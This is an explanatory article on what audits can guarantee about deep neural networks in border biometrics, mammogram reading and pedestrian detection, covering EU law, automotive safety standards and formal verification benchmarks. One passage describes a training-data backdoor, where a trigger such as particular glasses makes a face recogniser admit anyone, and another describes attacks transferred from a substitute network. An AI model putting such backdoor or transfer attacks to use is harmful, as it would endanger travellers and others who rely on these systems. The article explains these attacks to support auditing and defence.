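# Auditing deep neural networks in biometrics, healthcare and driving: what can be guaranteed

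## What an audit of a neural network can promise

In an audit of an AI system, its maker or an independent body systematically examines the system against stated criteria. When the system contains a deep neural network, the auditor examines the network, its data and how people use it, then states what users can rely on. Deep neural networks now recognise faces, read medical images and help drive cars, and a wrong answer in any of these uses can do serious harm.

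A face recogniser at an airport border gate compares a live picture of the traveller with the photograph stored in the passport. If it matches two different people (a false match), someone enters the country on another person's passport. If it fails to match two pictures of the same person (a false non-match), an honest traveller has to queue for an officer. A network that checks mammograms (breast X-rays) for cancer can miss one, or cause a healthy woman to be called back for needless tests. A pedestrian detector in a car can miss a person on the road, or detect one who is not there and make the car brake hard in moving traffic. In all three, the maker can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, and the right balance depends on the domain.

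### Networks, training data and test data

A deep neural network is a function with many layers of simple units, called neurons, whose numerical weights come from data. A neuron takes the outputs v₁, v₂, … of the neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the products to a constant b, the bias:

u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each neuron then applies an activation function to its weighted sum. A popular one, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and no biases. For the input (0, 1), the weighted sums in the first hidden layer are 1, −2 and 1, so the layer passes on 1, 0 and 1. The weighted sums in the second are 3, −2 and 8, so it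 passes on 3, 0 and 8. The output layer has one neuron for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the largest value.

An image network does the same arithmetic on pixel values, but with far more weights. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio et al., 2021) reports that such networks often have more than 100 million parameters. That is far too many to set by hand, so developers train the network. They choose its architecture, a set of training data, an error function that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and a learning rule that adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Other settings, called hyperparameters, stay fixed during training, and developers tune them on a separate validation set. Finally, they run the network on test data that played no part in training or tuning. A network can do well on the images it learned from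 and badly on new ones, so an auditor who wants to know how it performs in use has to look at its results on the test data.

Berghoff and colleagues divide this life cycle into five phases: planning, data, training, evaluation and operation, though in practice developers move back and forth between them. There is no standard design procedure, and much depends on the developer's intuition and experience. Because good data and computing power are expensive, many developers start from a network someone else has trained, or use data from outside sources. Another company may then hold part of what an auditor would like to inspect.

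### Why software auditing does not carry over

A second white paper with the same title, by Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022), gives three reasons why auditing a network is harder than auditing classical software.

The first obstacle to a guarantee is the number of possible inputs. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Ordinary programs can also have enormous numbers of possible inputs, but their code divides them into cases. If a program has a rule that refuses all expired passports, an auditor can read the rule and test it on a few. A trained network has no such list of cases, so a correct answer on one picture doesn't guarantee a correct answer on a slightly different one.

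A network's behaviour also depends on its training data. In an example from the 2021 paper, a network identified pneumonia in chest X-rays from the presence of a "portable" label on the image. The code was correct, but the network had learned a correlation that happened to hold in its data. An attacker can plant such a correlation deliberately by adding a trigger pattern to some of the training images and changing their labels. After this backdoor attack, the trained network behaves normally until the trigger appears. A face recogniser with such a backdoor could let in anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses and still pass an accuracy test, unless the test happened to include those glasses.

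People cannot easily read the inner structure of a neural network. An auditor can follow a small decision tree from question to question, but a network's decision is spread over millions of weights. How much the auditor can do about this depends on access. With white-box access, which covers the weights and the structure, an auditor can calculate how the output responds to each pixel, search efficiently for inputs that cause errors, and attempt a mathematical proof. Black-box access only lets the auditor submit inputs and observe outputs, which is enough to measure an error rate but not to prove anything about the network's inner workings.

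Manufacturers have commercial reasons to refuse white-box access. As a partial remedy, Berghoff and colleagues suggest building a substitute network that imitates the original and developing attacks on the substitute. This can work because attacks on one network often succeed against another. Real attackers can use the same method, so keeping the weights secret is not enough to make a product secure.

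### The parts of a guarantee

A usable guarantee specifies the property (what the network does), the inputs it covers, how certain it is, the assumptions behind it, and what it is about, which may be the network, the whole product or the maker's process. A claim such as "The detector finds 99% of pedestrians" leaves out most of this information, which a buyer or a regulator needs. Audit results come in several forms, which differ widely in what they specify for each part.

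An auditor may *prove a property for all inputs in a set*, for example that no change of up to 1% in the brightness of any pixels in one particular mammogram alters the network's answer. Huang and colleagues call a guarantee Boolean when the method either confirms the property or returns a counterexample. Where that is too hard, a method may still prove bounds on the property from one side or both. A proof gives the highest possible certainty, but only for a tiny set of inputs. The property in the mammogram example is local robustness, and the 2021 white paper points out that proving it for individual images does not make the system robust, because an auditor would have to prove it for all future images too. The proof also does not show that the network's answer is right. If the network missed a cancer in the original image, it also misses the cancer in every variant the proof covers.

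A guarantee of *an error rate below p with 95% confidence* covers the whole application domain, meaning the population of inputs and conditions the system is meant for. This is closer to what a hospital wants to know. The 95% means that if auditors repeated the test on many fresh samples, the bound they calculated would be true at least 95 times in 100. The main assumption is that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet. The guarantee allows some errors and does not specify which cases they affect. Berghoff and colleagues warn that a system can be better than existing technology on average but much worse for a subgroup, and give skin cancer detection for black people as an example.

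If an audit finds no failure, that result is only as reliable as the search was thorough. The 2021 paper reports that attackers who adapt to a defence have bypassed most of the defences researchers have proposed, so a network that withstood last year's attacks may fail against this year's. Finding a failure is much stronger evidence, because a single failure refutes any claim that the network never fails.

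An auditor may also certify that *the maker followed a sound process*, such as keeping training and test data apart or logging every change to the network. A sound process makes a good network more likely, but an auditor can't infer an error rate from it.

A trial audit by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, shows how much an audit's result depends on what is tested. They trained a network to classify 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was above 99%, according to slides by a co-author, von Twickel (2023), in *Towards Secure AI Systems*. Before testing, the auditors set a minimum performance requirement of more than 90% accuracy in heavy rain. The network failed, reaching about 79% on 2,580 pictures with simulated rain. When the auditors replaced the rain with a deliberate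 attack on the pixel values, accuracy fell to about 21%. The network passed a requirement that its training, test and evaluation data be independent of each other, which the auditors checked by reading the documentation and code and looking at the data.

With 2,580 independent pictures, the rain result has a sampling error of only about 1.6 percentage points either way. The assumptions behind it are much weaker. Alagarswamy and colleagues leave it to domain experts to judge whether the simulated rain resembles real rain and to set the threshold, for which they used 90% only as an illustration. They tested the classifier alone, without a car or the component that first finds the sign in the camera image. They chose traffic signs partly because the task was simple. When they compared possible subjects, they rated the detection of road users, including pedestrians, as more relevant to safety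 and more complex to audit.

### The white papers and the Certification Readiness Matrix

Both white papers came out of a series of workshops in Berlin organised by the Federal Office for Information Security (the German cybersecurity authority), the TÜV association (which represents technical inspection companies) and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI. The first workshop, in October 2020, covered how to audit AI systems, under which conditions, and where the limits lie. It also covered whether doing better than people or older technology might be enough if nobody can guarantee that a system will operate correctly in every case.

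The 2021 paper concluded that no generally applicable set of criteria and tools yet existed for showing rigorously that a network's errors were rare enough. It attributed much of the difficulty to trade-offs. Stronger defences against attack often make a network less accurate on ordinary inputs, and a wider task needs more data and is harder to verify. The paper recommended developing better methods, but also making audits easier by narrowing the task, simplifying the network and giving the auditor more access. There is some room to do this for a border gate, which has a fixed camera and controlled lighting, but much less for a car in city traffic.

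The second workshop, in October 2021, led to the 2022 paper and to a tool for tracking progress, the Certification Readiness Matrix. The EU's AI Act was then a draft, and Berghoff and colleagues wanted to know which of its technical demands auditors would be able to check once it applied. The rows of the matrix are the phases of the life cycle, together with the system's embedding in an organisation, a use case and the physical world. The columns are seven aspects:

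- security, meaning resistance to attacks;
- safety, the protection of people and property from harm;
- performance on the relevant measures;
- robustness to natural variation in the inputs, including situations missing from the training data;
- interpretability and explainability;
- traceability of data, design decisions and operation, for example through documents and logs;
- risk management.

Each cell receives a score from 0 (no auditability) to 10 (full auditability). *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as the characteristics, processes and design features that make it possible to audit a system. The scores therefore do not rate the quality of any network. A 10 for robustness would mean that auditors could fully check whether a network was robust, but the network might still fail.

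Traceability and risk management were rated the most auditable aspects, and performance was rated partly auditable. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability were rated lowest, and breakthroughs that would allow full auditability were considered unlikely in the near future. This order makes sense because inspectors have long experience with records and risk procedures and can extend what they already do. The four lowest-rated aspects mostly require them to make claims about inputs nobody has tried or calculations nobody can read.

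The numbers themselves deserve less trust. The applications in the workshop's ten talks were scored by intuition and experience, and each cell shows only the highest score. One favourable application could therefore raise the score in a cell for all the others. Only the combined matrix was published, so readers cannot compare border gates with cars. Mammograms were not scored at all, since the two medical talks dealt with a skin-lesion app and an international effort to benchmark health AI. A good performance score can also hide weaknesses. The talk on biometrics shows that a system may have a low measured rate of false acceptances, and defences against spoofing, and still be open to attacks on the network inside it.

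Berghoff and colleagues left bias, data privacy and human oversight out of their matrix. They called these very important and said that others needed to cover them, though they thought columns for bias and privacy would be easy to add. But bias is hard to separate from safety. A mammogram network that misses more cancers in one group of women than in another is biased, and it also endangers the women in the first group. Human oversight is just as hard to leave out when a radiologist, a border officer or a driver is supposed to catch the network's mistakes.

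The May 2022 white paper describes its scores as rough estimates and sets out a plan to produce a systematic list of scoring requirements, for every cell, within a year. The list does not seem to have appeared. In June 2023 von Twickel, who works at the Federal Office and co-wrote both papers, was still citing the May 2022 version when he presented the matrix. He wrote in his slides that methods and tools for auditing AI either did not exist or were not yet practical enough. In September 2025 the Federal Office's web page *Artificial Intelligence* mentioned a yearly workshop series but listed only the white papers of 2021 and 2022.

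*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), by another team, has since introduced a matrix with defined levels for assessing both the process and the outcomes of an AI system at each stage of its life cycle. "Basic" is the baseline that experts expect, while "Intermediate" and "Industry-Leading" stand for the state of the art and best practice. The Federal Office has turned to guidance for particular domains and to general audit criteria. It submitted a guideline on AI security requirements in cars to a United Nations working party in January 2025 (listed on GlobalAutoRegs' page *Federal Office for Information Security*), and by July 2026 it had published a draft audit framework for AI systems of all kinds (reported by the consultancy usd in *A5*, 2026).

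## What law and standards ask of biometric, medical and driving systems

A border gate, a mammogram reader and a pedestrian detector may contain very similar networks, but an audit has to support a different claim about each. The claim depends on which errors cause harm, who is harmed, whether anyone is trying to cause the errors, and whether a person has a chance to catch them. It also depends on whether an authority has set a maximum error rate.

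| | Face recognition | Mammogram reading | Pedestrian detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors | False match (an impostor enters, or police stop the wrong person); false non-match (delay) | Missed cancer; needless recall | Missed pedestrian; hard braking for nothing |
| People exposed | Travellers, passers-by, anyone in the database | Women who attend screening, most of them healthy | People in the car and everyone else on the road |
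| Attacker | Expected | Possible, rarely the main worry | Possible, but bad weather and odd scenes are the main worry |
| Human in between | An officer, mainly for rejected travellers | Usually a radiologist | The driver, or nobody in a driverless car |
| Number in EU rules | None in the AI Act; guidance for border gates has one | None that applies to all devices | An indicative one for fully automated vehicles |

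Human oversight helps less than the table may suggest. An officer at a border gate deals only with travellers the machine has rejected, so nobody checks a false match. A radiologist can catch the network's misses when reading every mammogram, but not when the hospital uses the network to decide which ones a radiologist reads. A driver may have only a second or two to react to a system's error.

### Face recognition under the AI Act

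Apart from outright bans, the EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education and biometrics, or because it is part of a product already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

The biometric entry in Annex III covers remote identification (finding out who someone is from a distance by searching a database), sorting people by their bodily features, and emotion recognition. It excludes systems meant only to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A gate that compares one traveller with one passport therefore probably needs no conformity assessment under the Act, and an auditor checks it against the border authority's own specifications. A camera that searches a crowd for wanted people falls under Annex III unless the Act forbids it. The European Commission's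 *AI Act* overview lists real-time remote identification by police in public places among the prohibited practices, though the Act allows narrow exceptions.

High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its name, must show that the system meets them. How it does so depends on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and published references to. A system that follows these standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

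Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider of a high-risk biometric system that has fully applied such standards may either check its own system or hire a notified body, an organisation designated under EU law to assess products. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body unless it can rely on "common specifications" that the Commission may issue as a substitute. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

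The notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. Annex VII of the Act gives it access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them, and it can demand further tests or run its own. It can also ask for white-box access, meaning the trained network and its parameters, but only after all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. An assessor who wants to attempt a mathematical proof therefore has to justify this access first.

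The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a system is already on the market by then, its maker can keep selling new units of the same type without complying until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore sell an unchanged face recogniser to private customers for years without the assessment.

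In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only gained time. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready.

### Medical devices and the pending reform

A network that reads mammograms is a medical device and must comply with EU medical device law before it can be sold there. Software that informs a diagnosis generally needs a notified body's approval, and the scrutiny increases with the harm a wrong decision could cause. The maker must also support its claims with a clinical evaluation, so accuracy on stored images is only part of the evidence it needs.

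The AI Act builds on this route. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain that AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law already requires third-party assessment. They work at the German Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of assessors, and they object that this classification takes too little account of risks specific to AI. If the product's own law lets the maker assess the product itself, the AI in it is not classed as high-risk by this route, however unpredictable the network is.

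For devices that do qualify, the amended Article 43 makes the AI Act's requirements part of the device assessment. The notified body gets the same rights to data, tests and, as a last resort, the trained network. The assessment also covers the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law and other product laws already give equal protection, so that makers can skip the duplicate requirements.

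The route may soon change, because in December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed a reform of device law that would also alter Annex I of the AI Act. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the proposal would move medical devices from Section A of the annex to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The July 2026 regulation made this move for machinery but left medical devices in Section A.

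Legislators were still considering the device reform in early December 2026. The Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal but added some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was expected to vote in December. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV association, whose members earn money from assessments, warned against removing devices from the AI Act in this way. Notified bodies would still examine medical networks after the reform, but the AI Act's technical requirements would apply to those networks only where device law adopted them.

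### Cars, and the American contrast

Cars are already in Section B. They need type approval, in which a national authority examines a vehicle type before sale and the maker then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type. The only parts of the AI Act that apply to them are the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and some closing provisions. The closing provisions oblige the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Jacobs and colleagues point out that no conformity assessment under the AI Act currently applies to vehicles.

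The 2028 date therefore does not apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector. For machinery, the European Parliament and Council ordered the Commission to write matching AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. For the other products in Section B, including cars, they said only that sector laws would include such requirements "in due course". Until then, member states may let companies test these products in real conditions to see whether they meet the AI Act's technical requirements.

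In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical imaging networks before sale, commonly by checking whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It can also approve planned changes to a network in advance. Carmakers, by contrast, certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The road safety regulator can buy and test cars, investigate defects and order recalls, but it does not approve car models before sale. An American audit of a driving network therefore mostly informs the maker's own decision to sell, and perhaps later an investigator. There is no general federal approval process for face recognition.

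### Who may assess, and against which standards

Two companies announced in March 2026 that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited them to assess biometric systems under the AI Act. DEKRA (2026), a German testing and certification company, said on 10 March that it was the first. Two weeks later BSI (2026), the British Standards Institution, announced a "temporary accreditation". Both accreditations cover remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, the three types on the Act's list.

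Accreditation confirms that an assessor is competent. Before the assessor can act as a notified body, a national authority must also designate it for particular kinds of system, and neither company announced such a designation. The July 2026 regulation introduced codes for these designations, but none for vehicles. An assessor of face recognition in crowds would need the code for remote identification and presumably the one for systems that process images and video.

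Notified bodies for medical devices may assess systems against the AI Act's requirements under their existing status if an authority has already checked their independence and competence against the relevant parts of the Act, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. Jacobs and colleagues report that some legal scholars object to the use of private assessors because they have contracts with the companies whose systems they judge.

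When the delayed standards arrive, they will give auditors of biometric systems clearer criteria, but they will also make independent assessment optional for many of those systems. The much older standards for testing biometric performance mainly prescribe how to measure an error rate and do not set an acceptable rate.

### Three standards for a learned driving function

Carmakers have more guidance, with three international standards covering different ways a pedestrian detector can endanger people. The standards are voluntary, but manufacturers commonly write them into contracts with suppliers.

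ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. The developer lists what could happen if a function fails and rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how well the driver or others could control the outcome. The ratings combine into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. At level D, random hardware failures that violate the safety goal should occur less than about once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). The standard sets no such rate for software, but requires the developer to trace requirements, review the design and test the code as rigorously as the level demands.

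This works for the chip that runs the network and for the program that loads its weights. It does not cover the typical failure of a learned function, which is not a malfunction. A network can calculate exactly what its weights prescribe and still fail to detect a man pushing a bicycle.

ISO 21448 (2022), the standard on *safety of the intended functionality*, covers harm from a function that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways. The developer looks for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a pedestrian half hidden behind a van, and sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, the developer has to improve the function or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody can list the unknown hazardous scenarios, so the developer needs enough varied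 testing to argue that few remain, and it sets its own acceptance criteria and test targets.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies both ideas to AI components in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less consensus than a full standard and can appear sooner. The developer derives requirements for the network from the safety goals of the whole car. For a pedestrian detector, these could include a maximum miss rate at a given distance and in given light. The developer also has to specify the inputs the network must handle, manage its data sets as safety-related products with their own requirements and checks, analyse the causes of errors, and monitor the component in use. This work supports the argument that the component is safe enough, which is part of the car's safety case. Of the documents an auditor can use, ISO/PAS 8800 fits trained networks most closely, but the developer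 still has to work out the maximum miss rate.

None of the three helps much against an attacker. Carmakers follow separate cybersecurity rules for that, chiefly ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155.

### The missing number

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) find that the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, and the Council of Europe's AI convention set neither a numerical limit on acceptable risk nor a technical method for checking it. They argue that this leaves AI regulation without its most important element. In aviation, they note, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous operation.

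One proposal would split the decision in two. A public authority would first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical tool with only black-box access would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass or fail on that basis. This would separate the value judgement about how many failures society will accept from the engineering assessment. The AI Act mixes the two. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose, so the law requires a number but lets the provider propose it. A notified body can question the choice but has no official figure to compare it with.

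The usual argument for leaving thresholds to sector rules and standards is that no single figure would suit exam grading, face recognition and braking. Some sector documents do give figures. Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommended in its 2015 guidelines for automated gates a false match rate of at most 0.1%, with no more than 5% of honest travellers rejected at that setting. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which at 50 km/h is one death per 500 million kilometres, though the manufacturer may justify a different measure.

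The reply is right about where the number should come from, but the sectors have set only some of the numbers needed. The Frontex figure is guidance for one-to-one gates, which the AI Act's biometric entry excludes. The systems that the entry covers do not yet have their standards. EU medical device law requires benefits to outweigh risks but sets no minimum sensitivity for all networks that read mammograms.

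Aviation's 10⁻⁹ figure applies to a function of the whole aircraft. Engineers do not assign a failure probability to the aircraft's software, which must instead meet process requirements that grow stricter as the danger increases, much as in ISO 26262. Aviation is therefore a stronger precedent for setting a numerical target for a car than for setting one directly for the neural network inside it.

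To convert a limit on collisions into a limit on a network's errors, an auditor has to know how the product is used. Suppose a rule allowed one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million hours of driving, and a situation in which only automatic braking could prevent such a collision arose once every 10,000 hours. The braking system could then fail in one such situation in 1,000. If a radar independently caught half of the pedestrians the camera network missed, the network could miss one pedestrian in 500. In a city where these situations arose ten times as often, the same network could miss only one in 5,000.

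## Mathematical proofs about a network

A verifier can show that a network behaves as required on far more inputs than anyone could test one by one. The user gives it the network, a set of inputs D and a condition on the output. The verifier then tries to prove the statement

for every input x in D, the output f(x) meets the condition

or to find a counterexample, an input in D for which the condition fails.

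For local robustness, D consists of a chosen picture x* and all pictures close to it. Researchers often measure closeness by the largest change to any one pixel value. If the limit is 1/255 of the full brightness range, each pixel of an ordinary digital picture can become one step darker, stay the same or become one step brighter. Even a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels then has up to 3^10,000 variants. If the network puts x* in class c, the output for c has to stay at least as large as all the others:

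f_c(x) − f_i(x) ≥ 0 for every other class i and every x in D.

The verifier calculates a lower bound for each of these differences. If no bound is negative, no other class scores higher than c on any picture in D.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless, while one that answers "proved" whenever it searches for a counterexample and finds none is complete but unsound, because the search can miss one. An auditor needs soundness most. Completeness guarantees only an eventual answer, and in practice users set a time limit that may expire first.

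### Calculating bounds

A network with one input and two hidden neurons can illustrate the main methods. The input x ranges from −1 to 1. Both hidden neurons apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, so h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x). The output is y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5. Since h₁ and h₂ always cancel, y is always 0.5. The verifier has to prove that y is positive.

Interval bounds are the simplest method. The verifier calculates the lowest and highest value of each neuron from the ranges in the layer before. Here h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so the lowest possible output from these ranges is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the highest is 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. The interval [−0.5, 1.5] contains every output the network can produce, so the method is sound, but it doesn't determine the sign of y. The intervals don't record that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x, so the calculation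 includes the impossible case where h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. In a deep network, this loss of information builds up from layer to layer.

Linear bounds keep some of the lost information by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above (x + 1)/2, the line joining its end points. It never falls below ax, for any slope a from 0 to 1. To get a lower bound for y, the verifier uses the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂:

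y ≥ ax − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (a − ½)x.

With a slope of 0 or 1, this bound drops to −0.5 at one end of the range, which is no better than the interval. With a slope of ½, it is 0 everywhere, and the matching upper bound is 1. The best verifiers therefore adjust the slopes automatically to tighten the bounds. In this example, even the best slope narrowly fails to prove that y is positive, because [0, 1] includes zero.

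Branch and bound divides the problem into easier parts. The ReLU has a kink at x = 0, so the verifier splits the range there. For x from −1 to 0, both hidden neurons output 0, and y = 0.5. For x from 0 to 1, both output x. If the verifier carries the symbol x through the calculation, it gets y = x − x + 0.5 = 0.5. The output is 0.5 in both halves, which proves that y is positive. Splitting alone is not enough, because plain intervals still give [−0.5, 1.5] on the right half.

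In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting the cases it can't yet prove, either by dividing the input range or by treating the two sides of a neuron's kink separately. Each neuron that could fall on either side may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons allow 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90. Tight bounds let the verifier dismiss most of these in large groups. A small set D also helps, because most neurons then stay on one side of their kink throughout it and need no split.

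A cruder method uses a single number for the whole network, the Lipschitz constant L. If the input moves by a distance ε, the lead of one class over another can change by at most L × ε, so the answer cannot change if the leading class is ahead by more than that. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that this check takes milliseconds per input and that researchers have applied it to models with billions of parameters. But L has to hold even where the network is most sensitive, so the check often fails to certify pictures that are in fact robust.

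### From Reluplex to a yearly competition

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first solver combining logical search with arithmetic that was designed for deep networks. Katz and colleagues tried it on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid colliding with another aircraft. The system's advice came from a table of several gigabytes, too large for the computers on board, so researchers had trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Each has 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs that describe the two aircraft. Reluplex checked ten properties of these networks. Some checks took seconds, others days, and a few never finished.

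Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method finds a counterexample, or rules one out, in a reasonable time for every network. NP-completeness describes the worst case, however, and Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that people routinely solve large problems of this kind. Better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for mixed-integer programs, which some verifiers use, between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

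Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools and a main track of 3,373 questions. The organisers ran all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong result.

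The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines adjustable linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108. α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, against six other tools, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

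The winner's 94% depends on which questions people submitted. Almost a third came from a single benchmark of text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and the winner settled every question in it. Without that benchmark, its share falls to 91%. Some contributors also removed easy questions before submitting, so the figure does not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on an auditor's own network.

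### Large networks and narrow properties

The ACAS Xu benchmark is no longer difficult. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of its questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. The winner's results on other benchmarks show that proof is possible for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, despite the difficulties Reluplex had.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
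|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Rules for turn advice over ranges of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Output stays above or below a limit over the whole input range | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same answer if pixel values change by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | Same answer if pixel values change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units | 0 | 36 | 9 |
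| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Same answer under changes to one pixel, several or all | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with more than three million neurons in its first layer alone. It left more than a third of the vision transformers' properties unresolved, although these networks are much smaller, with only two or three layers. They use more complicated functions than the ReLU, and these are harder to enclose between straight lines. The contributors had also kept only properties that a basic bound calculation could not prove.

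The traffic sign networks use weights of +1 and −1 to save memory and power. Two of the three recognise more than 95% of German signs, but no tool proved robustness for any picture. For 36 of the 45 questions, the winning tool found a change within the limit that altered the network's answer. An auditor can use such a result directly, because anyone can run the network on the changed picture and confirm the failure.

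The breadth of the property affects what can be proved as much as the size of the network does. The winner could prove statements about the whole input range of networks with millions of parameters when they had only two inputs, but for VGG-16, which has 150,528 inputs, each proof covers one picture and its close neighbours. Ladner and colleagues do not say how large the permitted changes to the pictures were, so readers cannot tell from their report how much disturbance the network can tolerate. In a benchmark about indoor robots, the winner proved that 93 of 100 classifiers kept their answer when the camera moved slightly. The benchmark's contributors describe typical movements as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, which is far less than a car's camera shakes.

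Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One 2026 benchmark includes networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. One network classifies 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of them that the answer stays right when pixel values change by up to 2/255. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 classifies only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% correctly. The shares with a proof are also test results with a sampling error, so they don't guarantee the result for the next picture.

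Verifiers contain mistakes too. The organisers counted at least one wrong result against eight of the thirteen tools. The winner had one and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. Another tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 vision transformer properties, but this result needs confirmation. The benchmark's contributors had removed the pictures for which an attack succeeded, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed, and the organisers counted ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks as wrong. Two benchmarks help expose such errors, one with answers known in advance and one with deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to output its full proofs so that a separate program can check them.

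### Deciding what to prove

The ACAS Xu rules make sense to a pilot because the inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can use ranges of distance, angle and speed to describe an aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching, and require that the network not advise "clear of conflict". But no formula over pixel values defines "pedestrian" or "tumour", and if one did, there would be little need to train a network. People who verify image networks therefore start from a picture with a known label and check whether the network's answer stays the same after small changes to the picture.

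This makes the provable properties much weaker than the ones a buyer wants. A border authority, for example, wants to know that no stranger can pass as the holder of a given passport, but a verifier can at best prove that no small change to one picture of a stranger turns a rejection into a match. None of the 2026 benchmarks concerned faces or medical images.

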